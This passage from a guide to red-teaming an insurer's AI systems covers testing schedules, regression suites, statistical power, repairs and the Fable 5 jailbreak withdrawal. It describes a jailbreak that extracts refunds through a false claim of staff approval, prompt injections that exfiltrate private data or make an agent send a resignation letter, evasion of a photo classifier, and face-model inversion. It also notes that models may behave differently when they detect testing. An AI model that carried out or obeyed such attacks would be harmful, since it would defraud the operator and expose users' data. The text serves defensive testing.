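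The insurer can usefully compare what an attack costs with what it earns. Suppose each conversation in the automated loop costs an attacker 80p. The 300 conversations, which produced 21 refunds, would then cost £240, or about £11 per refund. If a typical refund is near the £50 limit, the attack is profitable and a fraudster has reason to continue. Lowering the limit to £10 would make the same attack lose money without any change to the model.

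### Comparing versions and vendors

Chouldechova and colleagues explain that two success rates are comparable only if they describe the same thing and are measured soundly. The first condition requires the same requests, number of tries and rule for success. Ignoring it is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, an example they use. The second requires suitable requests and a judge that makes similar mistakes on both systems. Robust accuracy for the photo classifier is just as hard to compare when the size limits differ.

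Test sets of "harmful" requests often include some that aren't harmful, so a model can score badly without doing anything wrong. In one published set, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps. They also judged that, of ten other requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, only one clearly did.

Two careful tests can also seem to disagree when they measure different things. Timm and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one fixed attack that worked on most requests about weapons or hacking, and found none. Franco's attacker model could write a new message for each request, across ten kinds of harm, and a single success counted. Its attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 2.7% of attempts.

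The unit of counting can differ even within one study. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encodings, which succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.17% of attempts, compared with 8.5% for tree search. But an attempt meant one message for the disguises and one whole search for tree search. Franco tried six disguises per request, and they succeeded 80 times in all. Even if every success had come on a different request, the disguises would have worked on only about 1% of the requests, so tree search was still clearly better.

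Comparing versions of one model is easier, but the attack has to stay the same. Franco's success rate rose from 2.7% on Fable 5 to 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1, but Franco had switched to a newer attacker model between the two campaigns and didn't retest Fable 5 with it. Franco considers the direction of the change sound but its size uncertain. When the insurer's team adopts a better attack tool, it should test both the old and new versions of the assistant with it, if the hosting company still offers the old one.

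Vendors' products differ in the safeguards around the model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. Its Safety Index therefore shows what an attacker could do with each, but an insurer that added its own filter to an open model might get a better result than the model's score on the index.

Testing a model without attacks as a baseline helps separate the effect of a jailbreak from the model's ordinary behaviour. The benchmark in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* scores each system with and without attacks, using the same criteria both times. In FAR.AI's tests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 most technical requests at least once in ten tries. A model that detects signs of a test may also behave more cautiously than it would with a real customer,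 and no adjustment to the success rate can correct for this.

### How many tests a comparison needs

In the refund tests, the two human testers succeeded in 15% of their conversations and the automated loop in 7%. The testers made only 60 attempts, so their 95% range is wide, from about 8% to 26%. The loop's range is 5% to 11%. The team can't yet conclude that people succeed more often than the loop.

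Small changes in a low rate need far more tests. To tell a rate *p₁* from a rate *p₂*, the number of independent tests on each version is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 tests per version. With only 100 tests of each, the version with the 4% rate would show no more successful attacks than the other about a quarter of the time.

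Judge error further increases the number of tests needed. With the judge from the earlier example, true success rates of 2% and 4% would appear as 4.7% and 6.5%. The gap is smaller and the false alarms add noise, so the team would need about 2,740 tests per version. If every test costs money to run, having people confirm each apparent success would be cheaper than running the extra tests.

The team can often run fewer tests by sending the same messages to both versions and counting only those whose results differ. About 400 messages would be enough in the best case, where every attack that worked on the old version also works on the new one and another 2% of the messages also succeed. The real number will be higher because a language model may answer the same message differently each time. Sending each message several times can reduce that noise.

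## Setting the schedule: what to run at each change, each month and each year

A team that needs more than a thousand tests to tell two versions of an assistant apart can't run every test after every change. It has to decide which tests each change calls for, which to run on a fixed schedule, and how long a working attack may go unnoticed. Laws and standards set a few of these intervals, and the insurer has to choose the rest.

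### What a test can still alter at each stage

At the design stage, the insurer has no model of its own to attack, but engineers can still change the design easily. They can decide that the face model will return only "match" or "no match", or that the refund tool will check the account number before it pays. The hosted language model already exists, so testers can try prompt injections on a rough prototype before anyone builds the real tool. They can also train face models on public photographs to find out which of two designs leaks more, though not how much the real model will leak.

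During training, test results can still change the data, the method and the weights. The team can run white-box evasion attacks on each candidate photo classifier and ask for adversarial training if all the candidates do badly. The membership test depends on planted records, which engineers have to add before training starts. If they miss that deadline, the test has to wait for the next retraining. The insurer has no jailbreak test to run at this stage, because another company trained the language model.

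By the time of the release decision, the team can try all three attacks on the complete system. If the results are bad, the insurer can delay the launch, remove a tool or lower the refund limit. Retraining is expensive by then, and someone has probably announced a launch date, so managers should agree beforehand which results would stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts an internal deployment stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring, before the public release. The insurer could copy this by letting its staff use the assistant for a month first.

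After launch, the team can change prompts, filters and limits within hours, but it can't undo a leak. If an attacker has already collected 100,000 match scores, they still have them after the team hides the scores. A late inversion test is therefore much less useful than an early one, whereas a jailbreak that the team finds late may have cost only a few refunds.

Retiring a model ends the risk of evasion and jailbreaks, provided the old version has stopped responding to requests. A tester should send it one to check. A retired face model and every backup of its weights still hold information about customers. An inversion test is too late to improve that model, but a bad result may lead the insurer to delete the copies.

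### Why the three attacks need different rhythms

A face model with the same weights, outputs and query limits reveals the same information every month, so repeating an identical inversion test on it wastes money. The risk changes when engineers retrain the model, when the system starts returning new information, such as a more precise score, or when researchers improve the attack, as Smith and colleagues did.

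Evasion risk also depends on what happens to a photo before it reaches the model. If the web team raises the portal's JPEG quality to make photos look better, alterations that compression used to wipe out may survive. Attackers' skills change too. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes attackers moving during 2026 from asking chatbots for advice to having AI agents run whole attacks. That evidence comes from hacking rather than insurance fraud, but a fraudster with a capable agent may no longer need to know any machine learning to run PGD on a photo.

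Jailbreak risk changes fastest because it also depends on the system prompt, the tools, the documents the assistant retrieves and the attack techniques people publish. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a provider's new model version, a new prompt template or a revised set of documents can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. At the insurer, for example, a clerk who rewrites the guidance on storm damage changes what the assistant reads without an engineer reviewing the edit.

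### Events that should trigger a test

| Event | What the insurer runs |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the photo classifier | Clean accuracy, a new adaptive attack, crude edits |
| The portal resizes or compresses photos differently | The same evasion tests |
| Engineers retrain the face model | Membership and inversion tests, then masks and pictures |
| The face service returns a new output or allows more queries | Inversion from match scores |
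| Someone edits the system prompt or the policy documents | Regression suite |
| The assistant gets a new tool or a higher refund limit | Regression suite, then human testers |
| The hosting company changes the model, announced or not | Regression suite and an automated run, then human testers |
| Someone publishes a new attack, or the fraud department catches one | That attack, on every component it could reach |
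| The insurer changes supplier | Every test for that component |

The hosting company might replace the model without telling the insurer. The insurer should ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed version and written notice of any model changes, and should log any version number returned with each reply. It can also check for changes itself by running a program every night that sends the same fifty messages to the test copy of the assistant and counts the refusals. Borderline messages that the assistant refuses about half the time work best, because a small change in the model can noticeably raise or lower the number of refusals.

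Suppose the refusal rate on these messages rises from 50% to 60%. That adds only five refusals to a nightly count of 25, which could easily be chance. Over a week it adds 35 to an expected 175, nearly four times the typical random variation of about 9. The team should then run the regression suite, because the change in refusals alone doesn't show whether the new model is worse.

### What belongs in a regression suite

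The suite should include each stored attack's exact messages, success rule and technique, and the date the attack last worked. Running each attack ten times will catch a reopened jailbreak 89% of the time, even if the jailbreak works on only 20% of tries. The suite should also include harmless requests, as the refund tests did.

For the photo classifier, the team should store the PGD attack program and the original photos, and run its search again after each retraining. A photo altered to fool last year's weights may fail against this year's, even if a new search would succeed within minutes. The team can reuse crude fakes, such as a photographed screen, unchanged.

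Old attacks are worth rerunning because developers sometimes leave them unfixed. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request. The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged, with a success rate of 100%, and took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and had success rates of 99.6%.

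A regression suite containing that one public jailbreak would have exposed the problem before release. DeepSeek can no longer fix the copies people have downloaded, so when a model's weights are published, the test before release matters more than any later one. This is only one developer's product, though, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that some other companies' safeguards are much harder to beat.

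The opposite mistake is to trust an outdated test suite. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously attacks past, current and future versions of its Gemini models with prompt injections that try to make the model send out private details such as a passport number. Across 1,799 test prompts, attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

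They then developed new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself, and the best succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. The old prompts covered more tools than the new attacks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gemini 2.5 had improved in some respects. One search method that succeeded 98.6% of the time in the same scenario on the older model never succeeded on the newer one. But a team with only the old prompts would have concluded that it had fixed most of the problem.

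The insurer can guard against this by reporting results separately for attacks it added in the last three months. If no attack in the suite has succeeded for six months, the suite is probably out of date, regardless of any changes to the assistant.

Retraining a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. At worst, these attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

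That is a small difference on a small test, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They suspect that the tools find one trick and keep rewording it. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but one could pass its check by changing capital letters. The insurer should therefore sort its suite by technique and keep perhaps ten examples of each.

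### How long an attack stays open

A regression suite can't find new attacks, so the team also has to search for them. How often it should search depends on how long it can tolerate a working attack it doesn't know about.

Suppose new attacks start working at random times and the team tests every *T* days. On average, an attack waits *T*/2 days for the next test. Each test catches it with probability *d*, so the team needs 1/*d* tests on average, and every test after the first adds another *T* days. Repair takes *r* days. The mean exposure is then

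$$\frac{T}{2}+T\left(\frac{1}{d}-1\right)+r \;=\; T\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)+r$$

With *d* = 0.5 and a repair time of 10 days, mean exposure is 90 × 1.5 + 10 = 145 days for quarterly testing and 7 × 1.5 + 10 = 20.5 days for weekly testing. The table shows mean exposure in days for other combinations of *d* and testing interval, with the same repair time.

| Interval | Test catches 10% | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% |
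|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19.5 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Weekly | 76.5 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| Every 30 days | 295 | 55 | 28.3 |
| Every 90 days | 865 | 145 | 65 |
| Yearly | 3,478 | 558 | 233 |

In the middle column, moving from quarterly to weekly tests cuts the average time an attack stays open by 124.5 days. Moving from weekly to daily tests cuts it by nine more days but takes seven times as many tests. At that point, speeding up repairs would help about as much. Attacks also stay open for less time with a good quarterly test (65 days) than with a poor weekly one (76.5 days). If six new attacks start working each year and *d* = 0.5, an average of 2.4 are open at any time with quarterly testing and 0.3 with weekly testing.

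The formula's most doubtful assumption is that every test has the same chance of catching every attack. If each weekly run instead has a 90% chance of catching any given attack in one half of the set and a 10% chance in the other half, the average is still 50%, but mean exposure rises from 20.5 days to 45.4. An attack that the program can never find stays open until someone else notices it, however often the program runs.

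The formula also assumes that attacks arrive evenly through the year, although they may cluster after a conference or a product launch. It assumes that every repair works and that only the tests find attacks, but the fraud department may notice one sooner. The formula gives only the mean time an attack stays open. With quarterly tests and *d* = 0.5, one attack in eight survives three tests and stays open for at least nine months.

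The team can estimate *d* by planting weaknesses in the test copy. An engineer removes one protective instruction from its system prompt, tells nobody which, and records whether the weekly run finds the gap. If the run finds 6 of 20 gaps planted this way, *d* is roughly 0.3, at least for weaknesses of that kind.

### Weekly and monthly automated runs

The regression suite runs on every change because it takes few resources to run and its results are reproducible. The main argument against this is that it delays changes. Engineers will find reasons to skip a suite that takes a day, so the insurer should keep it under an hour and run longer searches separately.

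The insurer runs the automated attack loop against its assistant every week. Attackers publish often enough to justify that, but somebody has to read 52 sets of results a year. When repairs take ten days, a weekly run will find many attacks that the team is already fixing, so the team needs to keep a list of them. A monthly run costs less than a quarter as much and avoids most of that repetition, but it raises mean exposure from 20.5 days to 55. For the photo classifier, whose weights change four times a year, monthly trials of new crude edits are enough between retrainings.

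Astroware AI retrains HaloGuard, its filter for harmful prompts, on a weekly cycle. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes four days in which anyone can attack a fixed version of an agent behind the filter, followed by three days in which the company retrains the filter on the successful attacks. If the retraining works, an attack found on the first day remains usable for a week, and one found on the last day for about three days. The company rewards new and effective attacks and discards near copies. To test for data theft, it plants secrets in the agent's environment and checks whether their exact text appears in the reply, so the result doesn't depend on a judge that could make mistakes.

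In November 2026 Astroware added a second filter, which reads the model's answer as it appears. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) explain in *HaloGuard 2.0* that the company now traces each successful attack to the filter that should have stopped it. If the prompt was plainly harmful, the attack is used to train the first filter. If the prompt looked acceptable but the answer turned harmful, the attack is used to train the second, together with a safe answer to the same prompt. The insurer could sort its own findings the same way, assigning each to the hosting company's filter, its system prompt or its tools.

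There is still little evidence that this cycle works. *HaloGuard 1.0* does not measure how much harder each version is to beat, and leaves this "hardening curve" to future work. The contest accepts attacks only in English, including encoded English, although the filter's training data covers 46 languages.

OpenAI and Google run continuous attacks on their own agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, rewarding the model when it succeeded. Before settling on an attack, this model can test it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's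 chief executive.

The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human tests or in outside reports. In response to one new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and rolled it out to all Atlas users. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps one catalogue of attacks, drawn from human testers, automated testing, paid reports from outsiders and published work. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already have it and assign it an owner. They can block an urgent threat with a quick settings change, such as a rule about which tools may run after others, while they retrain the defences that take longer to update. Then they attack products such as Gmail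 with and without the new defence to measure its effect. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures. The insurer can't retrain its hosted model, but it can keep a similar catalogue and use quick settings changes to block urgent threats.

### Keeping some attacks out of the repairs

A team that finds attacks every week and repairs the system against them will soon get good results on those attacks. If it measures progress with the same attacks, it is testing on its training data. Gavish explains that Google keeps its training examples separate from its test examples. But a random split isn't enough when both sets contain rewordings of the same trick.

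Shi and colleagues used a stricter split. They trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that misused an email tool and kept a calendar tool out of the training data. The strongest attack had succeeded almost every time against the older model with either tool. Against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 53.6% of the time with the email tool and 94.6% with the calendar tool. A team that tested only the email tool would have reported a large improvement and missed that the model was still almost as vulnerable through the calendar tool.

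The insurer faces the same problem when it rewrites its system prompt to stop a known attack. It should withhold all examples of some techniques from the people who write the prompt, and run those examples only before major releases. Once the prompt writers have seen a withheld technique, the team should move it to the ordinary suite and replace it with a new one.

### People before major releases and outsiders every year

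Human testers find attacks that the automated loop misses, but hiring two for a fortnight costs the insurer £8,000, so it uses them before major releases. "Major" needs a definition, or staff will split large changes into small ones to avoid the testing. The insurer counts a release as major if it introduces a new tool or hosted model, or raises the refund limit. If six months pass without such a change, it brings testers in anyway. A company that releases a new version every week would have to rely more on testing at fixed intervals.

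OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly divides testing between automated evaluations, which keep up with frequent model updates, and expert "deep dives", which are partly meant to check that the automated evaluations measure the right things. The insurer's testers should likewise spend a day or two reading the loop's successes and failures before starting their own attacks.

All three systems get an independent test each year, because the insurer's own team wrote the scope and the success rules and may no longer notice what they leave out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to bring in outside testers. In November 2026, OpenAI let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded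 assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on settling disputes.

The yearly interval for independent tests is mostly a budgeting convention. If outsiders tested every quarter, much of their fee would go towards learning the system. But an assistant tested in September may have a new model by November, so a large change, such as a new supplier, should bring the next independent test forward.

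### Alerts that nobody reads

Frequent testing produces frequent alarms, and most of them will be false. Suppose the nightly check watches ten independent figures, such as the refusal rate and the length of replies, and each one raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary nights. At least one alarm will go off on 40% of nights, or about 146 nights a year, and the team will soon stop reading them. To get about four false alarms a year, the team has to set each threshold so that ordinary variation crosses it roughly one night in a thousand. Small changes will then take longer to detect, but the delay is worth accepting if somebody investigates the alarms that remain.

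Each alarm also needs a named owner and a default action if the owner does nothing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a monitored process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The insurer can use a less strict rule. If nobody has dealt with an overnight alarm by nine in the morning, the refund tool switches off automatically and customers who are owed money speak to a person.

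### A year at the insurer

All the figures in this calendar are invented. A tester's day costs £400, a stored message 5p and a conversation in the automated loop 80p. These tests run all year:

| Test | How often | Cost each time | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty messages to detect silent updates | Nightly | £2.50 | £900 |
| Regression suite for the assistant, 300 messages sent ten times each | At about 40 changes | £150 | £6,000 |
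| Automated loop, 300 conversations, and half a day to read the results | Weekly | £440 | £22,900 |
| Crude edits against the photo classifier | Monthly | £400 | £4,800 |

The rest follow the insurer's plans for the year:

| Month | Planned change | Additional test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Photo classifier retrained | Adaptive evasion test | £2,200 |
| February | Face model retrained | Membership, inversion and mask tests | £9,000 |
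| March | Assistant can change customers' addresses | Two testers for two weeks | £8,000 |
| April | Photo classifier retrained | Adaptive evasion test | £2,200 |
| May | None | Review of the regression suite and the locked attacks | £800 |
| June | Hosting company replaces the model | Two testers for two weeks | £8,000 |
| July | Photo classifier retrained | Adaptive evasion test | £2,200 |
| August | Face model retrained | Membership, inversion and mask tests | £9,000 |
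| September | None | Independent test of all three systems | £45,000 |
| October | Photo classifier retrained | Adaptive evasion test | £2,200 |
| November | None | None, to leave time for repairs | £0 |
| December | None | Review of the attacker table and new inversion methods | £800 |
| Any month | Unplanned events | Reserve | £10,000 |

The total is £134,000. The independent test comes in September so that the team can finish most repairs before winter storms bring the year's largest batch of claim photos. Testers run the February and August tests on a new face model before it replaces the old one, because the insurer can still choose not to release it at that point.

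The insurer pays for the independent test to find attacks that its own program would miss every week. The test takes a third of the budget and looks like poor value by the exposure formula, because even if it caught 90% of attacks, a yearly test alone would leave them open for 233 days on average. If the budget shrank, holding the test every second year would save an average of £22,500 a year.

Running the automated loop quarterly instead of weekly would save about £21,100. In the earlier tests, one login was enough to collect 12 refunds in an afternoon, which together could be worth up to £600. If a fraudster repeated that every day, the extra 124.5 days of exposure would cost the insurer nearly £75,000. The accounts department would probably notice well before then. If it noticed after two months, the losses avoided from one such attack a year would only just cover the extra cost of weekly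 runs.

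## From a finding to a fix and a retest

When a test reveals a working attack, the insurer's team reproduces it, finds the cause and rates its severity. The team then chooses a repair and tests the repaired system with new variants of the attack. It adds the attack to the regression suite, and the insurer tells the people the flaw affects. The easiest mistake is to block only the exact message in the report and close the case once the system refuses that message.

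### Reproducing the attack and finding its cause

A tester who didn't find the attack repeats it from a fresh login, on the same version of the system. For an attack that works 5% of the time, she needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it never works, she records the version and the number of tries instead of marking the report as false, because the hosting company may have changed the model since the attack was found.

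The team then removes parts of the attack one at a time. The testers' most reliable refund attack contained friendly conversation, a smaller request, and a claim that a staff member had already approved the refund. Suppose the full attack works in 24 of 40 tries, compared with 23 without the friendly conversation, 11 without the smaller request, and none without the claimed approval. Then the claim is essential, the smaller request helps, and the friendliness makes no measurable difference.

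This explains what persuaded the model, but not why the system paid the refund. An engineer reads the code and finds that the refund tool pays any amount the assistant requests, up to £50, without checking for an approval in the payment system. She then checks the other tools for the same fault, as Weissman's old procedure of generalising from each flaw suggests, and finds it in the tool that changes customers' addresses.

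### Deciding what to repair first

For each finding, the team notes who could use it today, how much harm each success would do, and how many times it could happen before anyone noticed. By these measures, the photographed-screen attack still ranks above the insider's attack on the photo classifier, which requires stolen weights.

A leak deserves a quick response even if nobody has exploited it, because no later repair can undo it. Temporary measures can start the same day, whatever order the permanent repairs are made in. The insurer can hide the scores, switch off refunds and send large claims to an investigator.

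### Repairs for altered photos

Adversarial training is the main fix for attacks that make small changes to pixel values. If engineers run a seven-step attack on each training photo, training takes roughly eight times as much computation, because every training step needs eight gradient calculations instead of one.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary photos may cost more. The insurer's classifier passes 96% of genuine photos. If adversarial training cut that to 88%, and customers sent 50,000 genuine photos a year, investigators would have another 4,000 to review. At £15 each, those reviews would cost £60,000 a year. The new classifier might still pass a photo taken of a screen, because photographing a screen changes far more than a few pixel values.

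Input checks suit that attack better. The portal could look for the fine pattern of lines that appears in a photo of a screen, or compare each photo with those from earlier claims. It could also require customers to film the damage in the insurer's app while walking round the car, which is hard to fake with a flat screen. But the insurer would need an exception for customers whose cars have already gone to the scrapyard, and fraudsters would try to use it.

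Engineers could also retrain the classifier on photographs of screens. The retest should then include printed pictures, tablets and different monitors, because a classifier that has learned to recognise one monitor may miss the others. An attacker can also try to evade an automatic check, so testers should attack the check and the classifier together.

### Repairs for a model that leaks

The simplest fix for the face model is to return "match" or "no match" instead of a score. Staff lose some information that helps them handle failed logins, but customers hardly notice. The original inversion attack can't run without scores, so it would fail in a retest even if the model were still vulnerable to other inversion attacks. The team has to retest with an attack that needs only the yes-or-no answers.

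Suppose the judges now recognise 9 of the 50 volunteers, compared with 19 before. Judges who were only guessing would get 9 or more right about once in 17 tests. The leak is clearly smaller, but the team can't tell whether it has gone.

Limiting each login to five attempts a day would reduce the criminal group's 100,000 queries a month to 30,000. At 2,000 queries per face, the group could attack 15 customers a month instead of 50. A customer with a poor camera will occasionally run out of attempts and have to phone.

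Neither measure helps against an insider who has the weights, which the testers used to recover 31 recognisable faces. Engineers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate photos and stopping training earlier. Differentially private training would reduce it further, but it would also make the face model less accurate, so the system would lock out more customers or let in more strangers.

The insurer could instead train a model on other people's faces, with their consent, and use it to compare each login photo with a stored one. The model's weights would then contain nothing about customers. The insurer would still need to store a numerical description of each customer's face, and an attacker might be able to turn those descriptions back into pictures, as with stored text embeddings. But the insurer can encrypt these descriptions and delete a customer's when they leave, whereas removing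 one person from a trained model usually means training it again.

### Repairs for jailbreaks and injected instructions

Only the hosting company can retrain the assistant's model to refuse more requests. It can also add or adjust the filters on messages and replies, which Anthropic calls classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes controls of this kind that the forum's members use or are researching, and their known limitations. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

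Retraining can change unrelated behaviour, and a classifier adds computation to every message and blocks some harmless ones. Neither fix can stop every attack. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

Narrower tool permissions can limit an attack even when the system doesn't recognise it. If the refund tool pays only into the bank account on the customer's record, a garage can't divert the refund to itself, however cleverly it words its invoice. This is less convenient for a customer who has just changed banks. The insurer must repeat the test if the assistant ever gets a tool that can edit bank details, because an injection could then change the account before triggering the refund.

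The assistant can write a false burglary story without using any tools, so the insurer can't fix this by removing a permission. It can still keep a copy of everything the assistant writes and compare it with the statements in new claims. That wouldn't prevent the jailbreak, but it would make the story much less useful to a fraudster.

### Retesting with fresh variants

Suppose the team tries two repairs for the refund attack. One adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant not to believe a customer who says that staff have approved a refund. The other changes the tool so that it pays only when the payment system shows that the customer is owed money or that staff have approved the payment.

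A tester who hasn't seen either repair writes 40 new variants. In some, the approval came by letter or from a branch manager. Others are in Polish or begin with a complaint about a different claim. The table shows how many refunds the tool paid.

| Test | Before | New line in the prompt | New check in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attack, 40 tries | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh variants, 40 tries | 22 | 17 | 0 |
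| Customer is owed a refund and asks for it, 100 tries | 96 | 92 | 95 |
| Customer truthfully says staff approved a refund, 100 tries | 94 | 51 | 93 |

The first row shows that both repairs stopped the reported wording. The second row shows that the new line did little to stop the variants, since a fall from 22 to 17 could easily be chance. After the second repair the tool paid none of the 40 variants, which by itself shows only that the success rate is probably below about 7%. The code is better evidence that the second repair worked, because the tool now has no way to pay without a matching record.

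The last two rows measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Customers who asked for money they were owed without mentioning an approval saw almost no difference, but those who mentioned a real approval lost nearly half their refunds because their messages looked like the attack. Harmless test requests should therefore closely resemble the harmful ones. In Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, for example, the harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones.

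If 300 customers a month mention a real approval, the new line in the prompt turns away another 129 of them. If each then phones, at £6 a call, the line costs the insurer £774 a month, and it would have to prevent 16 false refunds of £50 each month to cover that. The check in the tool costs almost nothing to run. The team keeps the check, removes the line from the prompt, and adds the variants and the harmless requests to the regression suite.

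### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a single jailbreak report. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had used, and by the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for that model.

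Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon took its report to the administration on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

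Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Tom's Hardware notes that this included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it blocked all users.

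The government's case comes mostly from unnamed sources. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness", saying the company dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had not exposed any special capability. When it tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

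Many outside experts agreed. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris of Luta Security to review Amazon's report, and she told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. Kahn reported in *Fortune* on 15 June that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. They argued that other models could do the same work and that withdrawing Fable 5 mainly hurt defenders. Anthropic chose Moussouris, so her view alone might carry less weight, but the signatories came from many companies, including competitors such as Google.

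None of this fully answers the government's concern. If the underlying model is unusually dangerous, an official may reasonably worry that a small bypass will lead to a larger one. The tests on weaker models show only what this bypass unlocked, so they can't rule out that a better one might unlock more.

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, nearly 19 days after losing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

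The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, a figure that belongs in the first row of the insurer's retest table. Anthropic's announcement gives no success rate for new variants. It also doesn't specify how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags, only that the number has risen. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported technique, but the rise in false alarms suggests she was partly right about the effect on defenders.

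### Narrow findings and a wide safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak only gets requests within this margin past the classifiers, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour. By 30 June, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor.

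A wide safety margin makes a bypass less likely to reach anything dangerous. It also leads to more minor findings, because it blocks more harmless behaviour. Someone who gets past it can truthfully report breaking a safeguard, and the report may alarm anyone who doesn't know where the margin lies. Amazon's finding didn't contradict the earlier tests, which had looked for a universal jailbreak.

Defenders bear much of the burden of these blocks. In a later post, Anthropic lists penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the activities that Fable 5 should block until the company can better identify legitimate users. The model also blocks a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The Resilient Cyber article reports that merely asking Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks triggered the classifier.

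When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model. If the insurer's assistant ran on Fable 5, some customers would be talking to Opus 4.8, which the red team might never have attacked, so the team would need to test both models. The insurer should also have a second supplier's model tested and ready, because on 12 June a flaw unrelated to insurance would have taken its assistant offline within hours.

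### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The Fable 5 dispute was partly about the severity of the finding, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its publication on 3 July. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

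| Axis | Question | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same |
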